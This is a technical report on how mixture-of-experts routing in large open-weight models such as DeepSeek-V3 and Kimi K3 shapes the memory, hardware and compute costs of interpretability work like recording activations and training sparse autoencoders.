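# What Mixture-of-Experts Routing Does to the Cost of Interpretability Research on Large Open Models

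## How a mixture-of-experts model works and what interpretability research needs from it

A mixture of experts (MoE) is a neural network in which some layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of input passes through only a few of them. Raschka, who writes guides to language-model architectures, calls it arguably the trick behind the recent wave of large open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An MoE model can hold far more weights than it uses on any one word, so its capacity can grow much faster than its running cost.

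Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs from the computations inside it, and it doesn't automatically get the savings that come from running only a small part of the model. A company serving a model pays mostly for the weights that run, but a researcher who wants to know what the model's parts do may have to account for all of them, including those that weren't used on the text being studied. For each kind of research, it therefore matters whether the cost depends on the weights that run or on all the weights.

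### One layer, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model and the main example from here on, each vector has 7,168 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector. The running total carried from layer to layer is called the residual stream.

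In each layer of a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. An MoE layer instead has a set of smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them each token uses. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) describes the router as one linear map followed by a selection of the highest scores, so it is very small, a single matrix with one column per expert.

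The experts themselves hold nearly all the weight. In the common design, which *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) writes out, each expert consists of three matrices:

$$E(x) = W_{down}\,\big(W_{up}\,x \odot \mathrm{Act}(W_{gate}\,x)\big)$$

Two matrices each map the input $x$ to a hidden vector, and one of these vectors passes through a nonlinear function Act. The expert then multiplies the two vectors entry by entry ($\odot$), and the third matrix maps the product back to the original width. Each hidden coordinate is an expert neuron, the smallest unit inside an expert that a researcher might try to explain.

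For each token the layer does the following. The router scores every expert. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and drops the others. It converts the surviving scores into routing weights $g_i$, runs the surviving experts, multiplies each output by its routing weight, and sums:

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The sum is written over all experts, but $g_i$ is exactly zero for those the router did not select, so the computer never has to run them.

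A toy layer that selects two of its four experts shows the arithmetic. The token's vector is $x = (1, 2)$, and the router's columns are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The dot product of $x$ with each column gives that expert's score. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open MoE model from the French company Mistral AI, keeps the top two scores and applies a softmax to them, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). The expert outputs below are invented.

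| Expert | Router score | Routing weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | not computed |
| 2 | 2 | 0.27 | (0, 4) |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | not computed |
| 4 | 3 | 0.73 | (2, 0) |

The layer's output is $0.27 \times (0,4) + 0.73 \times (2,0) = (1.46, 1.08)$, up to rounding.

Many newer models add a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's choices. If the toy layer had one and its output were $(1, -1)$, the total would become $(2.46, 0.08)$, and adding back the original $x$ would give $(3.46, 2.08)$ in the residual stream. According to Raschka, with a shared expert, many routed experts don't have to relearn common patterns, which leaves them more room to specialise. A shared expert is a small dense network inside the MoE layer, so methods from dense models carry over to it directly.

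### Variations that affect what a researcher can read off

DeepSeek-V3 follows this scheme with two changes, described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model uses a sigmoid function to convert each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, then divides the selected values by their sum. For the toy scores of 3 and 2, this gives routing weights of 0.52 and 0.48, where Mixtral's softmax gave 0.73 and 0.27. A routing weight of 0.5 means something different in the two models, so comparing their raw routing weights would be a mistake.

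The other change affects which experts the router selects. If a few experts received most of the tokens, the hardware holding the others would sit idle, so developers push routers towards an even load. DeepSeek-AI does this mainly by giving each expert a bias, which is added to its score only when the layer picks its top eight. The routing weight still comes from the original score. After each training step, the developers lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underloaded ones. In the toy layer, expert 1 has a sigmoid score of 0.73 and expert 2 has 0.88. If expert 1 has a bias of 0.2, it displaces expert 2, but its routing weight is still based on 0.73. An expert can therefore appear in a token's routing record (the stored list of selected experts and their routing weights) partly because of load balancing, even when an expert that wasn't selected had a higher original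 score.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a fixed hash function of the token's identity to pick the experts in the first three layers, so the same token always gets the same experts there, whatever the context. Anyone can compute that part of the routing record from the text alone, and it contains no learned choice to explain. The model also widens the residual stream fourfold, to $4 \times 7168 = 28{,}672$ numbers per token (a calculated figure), while each layer still receives an input of 7,168. Researchers recording the residual stream must therefore specify whether they mean the widened stream or the layer's input.

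Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives its shared experts the full vector but its routed experts a compressed version, because the data sent to experts otherwise grows with the number of experts in use.

### Total and active parameters

An MoE model has two parameter counts. The total count includes all its weights. The active count includes only the weights used to process one token, which are those in attention, the router, any shared expert, and the few routed experts selected in each layer. In a dense model the two counts are equal. Jiang and colleagues call the total the "sparse" parameter count, which is easy to misread as the smaller number.

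Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters, not the 56 billion its name suggests, because only the feed-forward networks come in eight copies, while each layer has a single attention block. Each token uses two of the eight experts in each layer, so 13 billion parameters are active. Jiang and colleagues note that compute per token is proportional to the active parameter count, while memory is proportional to the total. They also say that routing adds some overhead and that MoE layers suit batched workloads better than single requests.

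The set of active experts varies by token and layer, so the 37 billion active parameters are not a fixed smaller model that researchers could extract and study separately.

The table below lists the models that recur later in this report. The Mixtral and DeepSeek figures come from the developers' reports, and the Kimi K3 figures come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The figures for Kimi K2.6, a later release in the Kimi K2 line, come from a third party, ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*.

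GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has exactly the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, which takes the dimensions from GLM-5.2's configuration file. Counting the published weights gives 753 billion parameters. Z.ai's headline figures, 744 billion total parameters and 40 billion active, are for the earlier GLM-5. The gap of about 9 billion is close to the size of one extra MoE layer, so one figure may include an auxiliary prediction layer that the other omits, but this is a guess from the arithmetic. The release record on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *GLM 5.3*, lists 8-bit weights.

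Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. FP8 uses eight bits and FP4 uses four. MXFP4 is a four-bit format in which small blocks of weights share a scaling factor.

| Model | Total | Active | Layers (of which MoE) | Routed experts per MoE layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Vector width | Weight precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 13B | 32 (32) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4,096 | – | Jiang and colleagues |
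| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 61 (58) | 256 | 8 | 1 | 7,168 | FP8 mixed (training) | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1T | 32B | 61 (60) | 384 | 8 | 1 | 7,168 | – | ThakiCloud |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 43 (43) | 256 | 6 | 1 | 4,096 | FP4 for routed experts | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 61 (61) | 384 | 6 | 1 | 7,168 | FP4 for routed experts | *DeepSeek-V4* |
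| GLM-5.3 | 753B | 40B (GLM-5) | 78 (75) | 256 | 8 | 1 | 6,144 | FP8 | SemiAnalysis |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 93 (92) | 896 | 16 | 2 | 7,168 (3,584 for routed experts) | MXFP4 | *Kimi K3* |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405B | 405B | – | none | – | – | – | – | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |

The comparisons that follow use Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the dense baseline. DeepSeek-V3 has about 1.7 times as many weights in total and about one eleventh as many active per token. Most of the cost questions depend on which of those two ratios applies.

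Two more models of similar size had their weights released in October 2026. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion total parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Routing has become much sparser since Mixtral. Each token uses 25% of the routed experts in a layer of Mixtral, 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3, 1.8% in Kimi K3 and 1.6% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro (all calculated from the table).

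### Where the weights are

DeepSeek-V3's dimensions show how lopsided the split is. Each expert has a hidden width of 2,048. Assuming the three-matrix design, one expert holds

$$3 \times 7168 \times 2048 \approx 44.0 \text{ million weights,}$$

and the routed experts together hold

$$58 \text{ layers} \times 256 \text{ experts} \times 44.0 \text{ million} \approx 654 \text{ billion,}$$

or 97% of the reported 671 billion. These are calculated figures, but the report's own numbers offer a check. The calculation leaves about 17 billion weights for everything else. The attention dimensions in the report account for 11.4 billion of those, and the 58 shared experts for another 2.6 billion. Eight routed experts in each of 58 layers come to 20.4 billion, and adding the 17 billion that every token has available gives 37.5 billion, against a reported 37 billion active. Part of the small excess is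 the table of token vectors, from which each token reads only one row.

By the same calculation, routed experts hold about 96% of Mixtral's weights and about 97% of both DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and Kimi K3's. The calculation for Kimi K3 has to use the compressed width of 3,584, because at full width the routed experts alone would come to 5.4 trillion weights, nearly twice the model's total.

The share in routed experts has hardly moved, then, from Mixtral to Kimi K3. The number of pieces has. Mixtral has 256 routed experts across all its layers, DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 and Kimi K3 has 82,432. Counting neurons makes the effect on interpretability easier to see. A token passes through about 0.9 million expert neurons on its way through Mixtral and about 1.1 million in DeepSeek-V3, shared experts included. But Mixtral has 3.7 million expert neurons in all, and DeepSeek-V3 has 30.5 million. Tracing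 one token is about the same size of job in both models by this measure, while a full inventory is eight times larger in DeepSeek-V3. (These counts too are calculated. They say nothing about how hard any single neuron is to explain.)

### Four operations and what they need

Most research on a model's internals combines four operations, and their costs depend on different things.

The first step is to record activations, which are any intermediate values the model computes while processing a token. The researcher runs text through the model and saves chosen activations, such as the residual stream after layer 30. This requires a working copy of the model, enough compute to run it over a lot of text, and software that exposes the intermediate values. An MoE layer has more places to record from than a dense one: the vector entering the layer, the router's scores, the hidden vector inside each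 selected expert, each expert's separate output, and the weighted sum.

The next job is to make the recordings legible. Individual coordinates of an activation rarely match anything a person would recognise, because a model typically represents many more concepts than it has coordinates and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a dictionary, a second and much simpler network that rewrites each activation in more readable terms. The standard kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). From an activation $a$ it computes a long list of non-negative strengths $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

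$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes $\hat{a}$ close to $a$ while keeping most strengths at zero, either by penalising their sum or by setting a fixed limit on how many can be non-zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, called a feature. Ideally, each feature matches one recognisable concept, but training does not guarantee this.

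At the token "Rhine" in the sentence "The ferry crossed the Rhine at dawn", a model's activation might be a vector of 7,168 unreadable numbers. A good SAE might rewrite it as 3.1 times a "rivers" direction plus 1.4 times a "places in Germany" direction, plus a few weaker terms and a small error. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The SAE describes what is present at that point in the model, but not how it got there.

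A transcoder addresses the "how". It has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the output $y$ of a component, such as a feed-forward layer, from the component's input $x$. If the layer responds to the Rhine by adding information about Germany, a transcoder could show that step as one feature that activates on the river's name and adds the "Germany" direction to the output. A transcoder for a dense layer has to imitate only one feed-forward network, but an MoE layer uses different small sets of experts for different tokens, so a transcoder for the whole layer must also reproduce the effect of switching between them.

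The word "sparse" has two unrelated uses here. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) it means few features are active at once, and in routing it means few experts run. An SAE can be trained on a dense model, and an MoE model's residual stream is an ordinary, non-sparse vector.

The third operation is labelling. Training a dictionary produces a set of numbered directions, or features, and someone has to find out what each one represents. Usually a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is strongest, proposes a description, and tests whether the description predicts the feature's strength on new text. Expert neurons and whole experts can be labelled the same way. The work grows with the number of things to label and the amount of text needed to find good examples of each. If the load is even, a routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 processes one token in 32 on average, so examples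 of its behaviour accumulate more slowly than those of a dense layer.

A feature's label is based only on correlation, so researchers test whether the feature does what the label implies by changing the activation and watching the output. For example, they remove the "rivers" direction at "Rhine" and check whether the model still continues the sentence as though the Rhine were a river. This fourth operation needs little text but requires repeated runs of the model, with edits partway through each run. In an MoE model, the edited vector also reaches later routers, which may then select different experts.

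A model runs in one of two modes. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of a given text in parallel. In decode, it generates new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Recording activations on existing documents requires only prefill. Studying a model's own reasoning requires decode to generate the text, though a researcher can save that text and collect the activations later in prefill.

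Decoding and prefill put very different demands on an MoE layer. When DeepSeek-V3 decodes a single text, it runs 8 of the 256 routed experts in each layer at each step. In prefill, if each token picked its eight experts evenly and independently, a passage of 100 tokens would already use about 245 of the 256 (calculated). Real routing is less even. Jiang and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens in Mixtral's middle and last layers share experts more often than chance would predict, so the true number for a short passage is probably lower. Over the millions of tokens that a typical dictionary needs, however, nearly every expert will run at some point, so the researcher needs all of their weights available.

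## Memory needed to host the model

*CCAMoE* (2026), a paper on running MoE models that are too big for the GPU, explains that an MoE model's memory needs follow its total parameter count because different tokens may use different experts. DeepSeek-V3 therefore needs as much memory as a dense model with 671 billion parameters.

### Weights, cache and buffers

The memory for the weights is the total parameter count times the size of one weight, which is two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. The table below includes Llama 4 Maverick, an MoE model from Meta with 400 billion total and 17 billion active parameters. The GPU counts leave a fifth of each GPU's memory free for everything other than weights. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 GB of memory and its successor, the H200, has 141 GB. The memory figures and GPU counts are calculated.

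| Model | Total parameters | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100s needed (16 / 8 / 4 bits) | H200s needed (16 / 8 / 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB | 21 / 11 / 6 | 12 / 6 / 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB | 13 / 7 / 4 | 8 / 4 / 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 800 GB | 400 GB | 200 GB | 13 / 7 / 4 | 8 / 4 / 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 94 GB | 47 GB | 24 GB | 2 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

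Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B need the same number of GPUs in every case, although each token uses 17 billion weights in Maverick and 405 billion in Llama.

The free fifth of memory has to hold the attention cache, which stores information about earlier tokens for use in processing later ones. DeepSeek-V3's cache is unusually small. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each layer caches one compressed vector and one short positional key per token, whereas ordinary attention caches full keys and values for every head. The vector has 512 entries and the key has 64, which comes to about 70 KB per token over 61 layers at 16 bits per entry. A text of 163,840 tokens would then need 11.5 GB (calculated), although some servers keep a separate copy on each GPU.

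Recorded activations also take up memory. One layer's residual stream takes 14 KB per token at 16 bits, or 1.4 GB for a batch of 100,000 tokens. Recording all 61 layers for the same batch takes 87 GB, so researchers who need every layer should probably write the activations to disk during the run.

DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek-AI built on the DeepSeek-V3 architecture, with the same parameter counts. vLLM is a widely used serving engine, and its recipe *DeepSeek R1* runs the model at 8 bits on eight H200s by default. Those GPUs have 1,128 GB of memory in total, and the weights take up 671 GB. Six GPUs would be enough by the estimates in the table, but they usually come eight to a server. At 16 bits, the model would need a second server.

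DeepSeek-AI assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour for the H800, a relative of the H100, when it estimated the cost of its own training run. At that price, eight GPUs cost $16 an hour, or about $11,500 for a month of continuous hosting (calculated; H200s may well cost more). A research group pays this even when the model is idle between experiments.

### Why not load only the active experts?

It makes sense to keep all 256 routed experts in a layer in memory even if a token uses only 8 of them, because nobody knows in advance which 8 the token will need. The router in layer 30 scores the vector that comes out of layer 29, so the full list of a token's experts is known only after the token has gone through the model, and the next token has a different list.

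A short calculation gives the number of experts that a text needs. Suppose each token picks $k$ of $N$ experts uniformly and independently of the other tokens. One token misses a given expert with probability $1 - k/N$, and $T$ tokens all miss it with probability $(1-k/N)^T$. The expected number of experts that at least one token uses is therefore

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^T\right).$$

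*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to Qwen3, a family of open MoE models in which each token is routed to 8 of 128 experts. Sixteen tokens should together activate about 82 of the 128. The next table shows the same calculation for three other models.

| Tokens | Mixtral (2 of 8) | DeepSeek-V3 (8 of 256) | Llama 4 Maverick (1 of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
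| 1 | 2 (25%) | 8 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| 8 | 7.2 (90%) | 57 (22%) | 7.8 (6%) |
| 64 | 8 (100%) | 222 (87%) | 51 (39%) |
| 256 | 8 (100%) | 256 (100%) | 111 (87%) |
| 1,000 | 8 (100%) | 256 (100%) | 128 (100%) |

In Mixtral, a single sentence is enough to activate every expert in a layer. It takes a long paragraph in DeepSeek-V3 and a page or two in Maverick, where the router selects just one routed expert per token. Sparser routing delays the point at which a text needs the whole layer by only a few hundred tokens, and a corpus for training a dictionary contains millions.

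Real routers don't distribute tokens uniformly or independently, and both departures usually reduce the number of distinct experts used. If some experts are more popular than others, tokens go to them repeatedly and take longer to reach the rest. If neighbouring tokens tend to share experts, as they do in Mixtral's middle and last layers, each new token adds fewer new ones. In an extreme case, if the tokens of a DeepSeek-V3 text came in runs of four with identical routing, 64 tokens would count as 16 and use about 102 experts, compared with the 222 given by the formula.

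There seems to be no measured count for DeepSeek-V3, but overlap of this kind can't keep the number of distinct experts low for long. With the same runs of four, 1,000 tokens would count as 250 and still use essentially all 256 experts. Over short stretches, the number affects speed as well as memory. Amankulov and Mamatin (2026), in *The Limits of Speculation*, counted the distinct experts that Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B used on runs of up to 11 tokens. This count predicted how long the model took to process a run better than any other single measure they tried.

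*XShare* (2026) reports that during generation, a batch of 32 tokens uses 62% of a model's experts and a batch of 64 uses 95%. This increase is larger than the formula allows for any model. If 32 independent tokens leave 38% of the experts unused, 64 should leave 38% of that 38%, or 14%, unused. The two batches may have contained different kinds of text. Either way, a researcher with a corpus needs all the weights to be available, though they don't all have to be on a GPU at the same time or take up 16 bits each.

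### Storing each weight in fewer bits

The format in which developers publish a model affects the memory it needs about as much as its size does. DeepSeek-V3 takes 671 GB in the 8-bit format, which is less than the smaller Llama 3.1 405B takes at 16 bits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many weights as DeepSeek-V3, but its routed experts use four bits each, so it needs only about 1.3 times the memory, roughly 0.85 TB. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights come to about 1.5 TB in four-bit form, which is more than one server of eight H200s can hold. (These are all calculated figures.)

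A fairly large MoE model can fit on a single GPU when it is released at four-bit precision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and fits on one H100, according to NVIDIA's *GPT-OSS-120B*. At 16 bits, the same weights would take 234 GB. The *Inference Service Overview* from Jetstream, an academic cloud service, lists the model at its native four-bit precision for October 2026.

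Running a model at its release precision loses no accuracy, because the released weights are already rounded to that precision. Compressing them further produces a slightly different model. Small rounding errors can have a large effect in an MoE model because they can change which experts are used. In a model that picks eight experts per token, the eighth and ninth highest router scores may be nearly tied, and a tiny change then swaps one expert for another. A researcher who can only run a 4-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3 should at least compare its routing record with one from someone who has the 8-bit version, using the same text.

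Some interpretability methods also need gradients, which measure how much a small change in an activation would change the output. Software can still compute them when the weights are stored at low precision. When a layer computes $y = Wx$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is the gradient with respect to $y$ multiplied by the transpose of $W$. The weights stay fixed, so the software can unpack each matrix to 16 bits just before using it and discard the copy afterwards. QLoRA, a common method for fine-tuning large models on small hardware, sends gradients through frozen 4-bit weights in this way. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-V3 in mixed 8-bit precision, so gradients at 8 bits work at this scale.

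Serving engines get much of their speed from forward-only code, so a researcher who wants gradients usually has to switch to slower software. If that software also rounds activations to 8 bits, the rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere, which blocks the gradients. The usual fix is to treat the function as a straight line in the backward pass. A backward pass also needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so the researcher must either use more memory to store them or compute them again.

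### Keeping the experts in CPU memory

CPU memory is much cheaper than GPU memory, and many systems for running MoE models on small hardware keep most of the experts in CPU memory. When a token needs an expert that isn't on the GPU, the system can either copy the expert's weights to the GPU or send the token's vector to the CPU, compute the expert's output there, and send the result back.

*Fiddler* (2024) supports sending the token's vector to the CPU. Copying the missing weights to the GPU instead took around 50 milliseconds on the modest GPUs it tested. In DeepSeek-V3, one expert is 44 MB at 8 bits and one token's vector is 14 KB, a ratio of about 3,000 to 1 (calculated). But CPUs are slow at the arithmetic. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) puts their 16-bit throughput at commonly less than a tenth of a GPU's. The GPU also has to wait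 for the CPU's result at every layer.

Whether to compute missing experts on the CPU or copy their weights to the GPU depends on how many tokens share each expert. *Ostinato* (2026) derives that, apart from overheads, dividing the work between the two saves time when the GPU is faster on the experts it already holds and the CPU can compute the missing ones sooner than the system could copy them over and run them. The CPU is often faster with one token per expert, but copying the weights once is clearly better with thousands.

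Offloading suits the second kind of job, recording activations on existing text. *Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading* (2023), which worked with Mixtral, explains that the system can load each layer once for a whole prompt but has to load each layer again for every token it generates.

To estimate the size of the gap for DeepSeek-V3, suppose all its routed experts start in CPU memory at 8 bits per weight and the connection between CPU and GPU moves 50 GB per second.

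- To generate one token, the model needs 8 experts in each of 58 layers, about 20.4 GB, which takes 0.4 seconds to copy. A reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens would spend over an hour on copying.
- To process a batch of 100,000 tokens of existing text, it needs all 654 GB of routed experts once. That takes 13 seconds, or 0.13 milliseconds per token.

Copying therefore takes about 3,000 times longer per token in generation. Keeping the most frequently used experts on the GPU reduces this time only slightly here, because 60 GB of spare GPU memory holds only about 9% of DeepSeek-V3's routed experts.

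A small experiment on very old hardware confirms that larger batches help. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes a system that streams experts from CPU memory to the GPU. The first version split prompts into 256-token segments and resent all the experts for each segment. A 947-token prompt took 51.9 seconds that way and 35.0 seconds in a single pass. Part of the speedup came from the arithmetic, which also runs more efficiently on larger batches.

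### Running one layer at a time

A fixed text allows an even more frugal arrangement. Layer 12 needs only the residual stream that layer 11 left behind for each token of the text. The researcher can therefore push the whole corpus through one layer before loading the next:

1. Look up the starting vector of every token and keep these vectors in CPU memory.
2. Load the first layer's weights onto the GPU, run all the texts through it in batches, and overwrite the stored vectors with the results.
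3. Delete that layer's weights, load the next layer, and repeat until the layer of interest.

One MoE layer of DeepSeek-V3 has $256 \times 44.0$ million, or about 11.3 billion, routed parameters. Attention and the shared expert bring the total to about 11.5 billion parameters, which take up 11.5 GB at 8 bits each or 23 GB at 16. A single 80 GB GPU can hold the layer with plenty of room for batches, whereas hosting the whole model takes a server with eight larger GPUs. The attention cache also needs less memory, because only the current layer's part has to be stored at a time.

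The sweep only has to run through layer 37 to record the residual stream after that layer. The researcher doesn't have to download the remaining 24 layers, which hold about 276 GB of weights at 8 bits.

The stored vectors set the limit on how much text can go through in one sweep. Ten million tokens take 143 GB at 16 bits, so a larger corpus has to go through in chunks, with one more reading of the weights for each. Reading 37 layers takes about 80 seconds from a disk that delivers 5 GB per second, probably less time than the GPU needs to process ten million tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more demanding, because its widened residual stream takes 57 KB per token. (All of these figures are calculated.)

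*A Survey on Inference Optimization Techniques for Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) describes loading weights a layer at a time, from CPU memory or a solid-state disk, as the traditional form of offloading, and criticises it for loading every expert when only a few run. The criticism is fair when one person is chatting with the model, since most of each loaded layer goes unused, but it matters little for a corpus of millions of tokens, where nearly every expert runs. No interpretability group seems to have published a recording run of this kind on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, so the estimates above are untested, and someone would have to write and debug the software.

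This method's main limitation is slow text generation. Every new token has to go through all 61 layers before the model can start on the next one. At 5 GB per second, reading the whole model takes about 134 seconds, so an answer of 10,000 tokens would take more than two weeks. Generating thousands of answers in parallel would reduce the average time per answer, because each pass through the model adds one token to all of them, but the batch would still take 10,000 passes.

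A researcher who wants to study a model's own reasoning can get around this by having a commercial provider generate the text, then running that text through the model one layer at a time. The provider's copy may run at a different precision, in which case the recorded activations won't exactly match those that produced the text. The researcher can also edit an activation and observe the effect on the next-token prediction, but this requires running the later layers too. Quick interaction with the model, such as trying dozens of edits on a long answer, requires a fully hosted copy.

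### Pruned models and altered routing

Removing parts of the model also saves memory. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, deleted half of the expert neurons in several models, which cut the models' GPU memory use by 36–43%. This may suit a company that only needs good answers, but an interpretability researcher would be studying a different model. An explanation of the pruned model may not hold for the original, and the researcher can't easily check whether it does without the original at hand.

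Some serving methods change the model less visibly, by altering which experts process each token. The system that Oncescu and colleagues built keeps only the first few of each token's chosen experts, then fills the remaining places with experts that other tokens in the same batch are already using. On two Qwen3 models, with batches of 16, this made the MoE layers 39% and 15% faster during generation without a significant loss of accuracy. It doesn't reduce the memory needed to store the model. Because a token's experts then depend partly on which other requests arrive at the same time, a routing record from such a server wouldn't describe the model as its developers released it. Researchers recording activations on borrowed infrastructure need to know whether it reassigns experts this way.

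### Shared deployments

Many researchers can also share one hosted copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with US government funding, lets users read and change the values inside the models it hosts, whereas ordinary commercial services return only text. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight software library, which turns the code into a graph of operations. The server runs the graph on a model already loaded across several GPUs and sends back the results. Users can develop an experiment on a small model on their own computers, then send the same code to a large one.

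NDIF's own pages don't make clear which large MoE models it serves now. Its introductory page mentions "DeepSeek-R1 models", which could mean the full model or the much smaller dense models that DeepSeek-AI trained on R1's output. An April 2026 version of NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20b, an MoE model with 21 billion parameters. The most specific evidence is a June 2026 copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* on an unofficial mirror site. It lists the 671-billion-parameter R1 as "Warm", which presumably means that the server loads the model on request, and two smaller Llama models as "Hot".

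That reading fits the hardware listed in the same copy, which is one server with eight H200s and six smaller servers with four A40s each. R1 at 8 bits takes 671 GB of the large server's 1,128 GB, and Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits takes 810 GB, so the two can't fit in its memory together. A researcher who needs R1 for a week of recording therefore competes with everyone who wants to use Llama.

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computers are also open only to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, though anyone can run the NNsight software on their own machines. Shared access is better suited to small experiments than to bulk recording. Editing one activation and reading the next word sends back a few kilobytes, but the recordings for a dictionary can run to terabytes. These have to cross the network unless the service lets users train the dictionary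 on its own computers.

### Who can't run these models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed the machine-learning literature and found a growing gap in the study of large models' internals. Work on MoE models shows the same gap. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons in 12 MoE and dense models. They reported that limits on GPU memory and compute kept them from including the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, but they expect their findings to hold for those models because their routing sparsity is similar.

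That expectation is reasonable but goes beyond their data. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they name as the sparsest model in their study, uses about 6% of its experts per token, and DeepSeek-V3 uses 3%. Their main result is that neurons tend to be easier to interpret in models with sparser routing, but DeepSeek-V3 is sparser than any model they measured and more than twenty times the total size of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about 60 GB at 16 bits, which fits on one H100. Running the same study on DeepSeek-V3 would require a large server or the layer-by-layer method.

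Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, had the hardware to run the full R1 model. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announces two sparse autoencoders for R1, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics, and calls them the first public ones for a model of this scale. Goodfire ran R1 on its own inference engine and describes running it at scale as an engineering challenge. Because most independent researchers can't easily run R1, the company also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly.

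The SAEs are small. The example code on Goodfire's download page loads one on a CPU, and the file name suggests that it belongs to layer 37. With the databases, someone with a laptop can read a feature's strongest passages and propose a description of it. Testing that description on a new sentence requires R1's activation at that layer. Computing this activation takes roughly 400 GB of weights at 8 bits, though one GPU could do it with a layer-by-layer sweep. Such a sweep is impractical for Goodfire's steering experiments, which changed a feature's strength while R1 was writing its answer, because they need all 671 billion parameters loaded for every token.

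## Compute per token

DeepSeek-V3 takes as much memory to host as a dense model of 671 billion parameters, but only about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model of 37 billion. Recording activations on existing text benefits from most of this reduction in arithmetic. Generating text benefits less, because the GPU then spends its time reading weights rather than multiplying them. The reduction doesn't help with training a dictionary, because the compute required doesn't depend on the number of active parameters.

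### Two operations per active weight

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. Each weight in a matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass, which takes a token from input to prediction, costs about

$$C_{forward} \approx 2 \times N_{active}$$

operations per token. That comes to 74 billion operations for DeepSeek-V3 and 810 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, or 11 times as many.

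*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3's parameters module by module, which allows a more exact count. The totals below are calculated from that list and exclude the table of token vectors, because the model only looks up one row of it per token, without multiplying anything.

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Weights used per token | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
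| Attention, 61 layers | 11.4B | 22.8B |
| Feed-forward networks in the 3 dense layers | 1.2B | 2.4B |
| Experts, 9 in each of 58 layers | 23.0B | 46.0B |
| Routers | 0.1B | 0.2B |
| Output matrix | 0.9B | 1.9B |
| Total | 36.6B | 73.2B |

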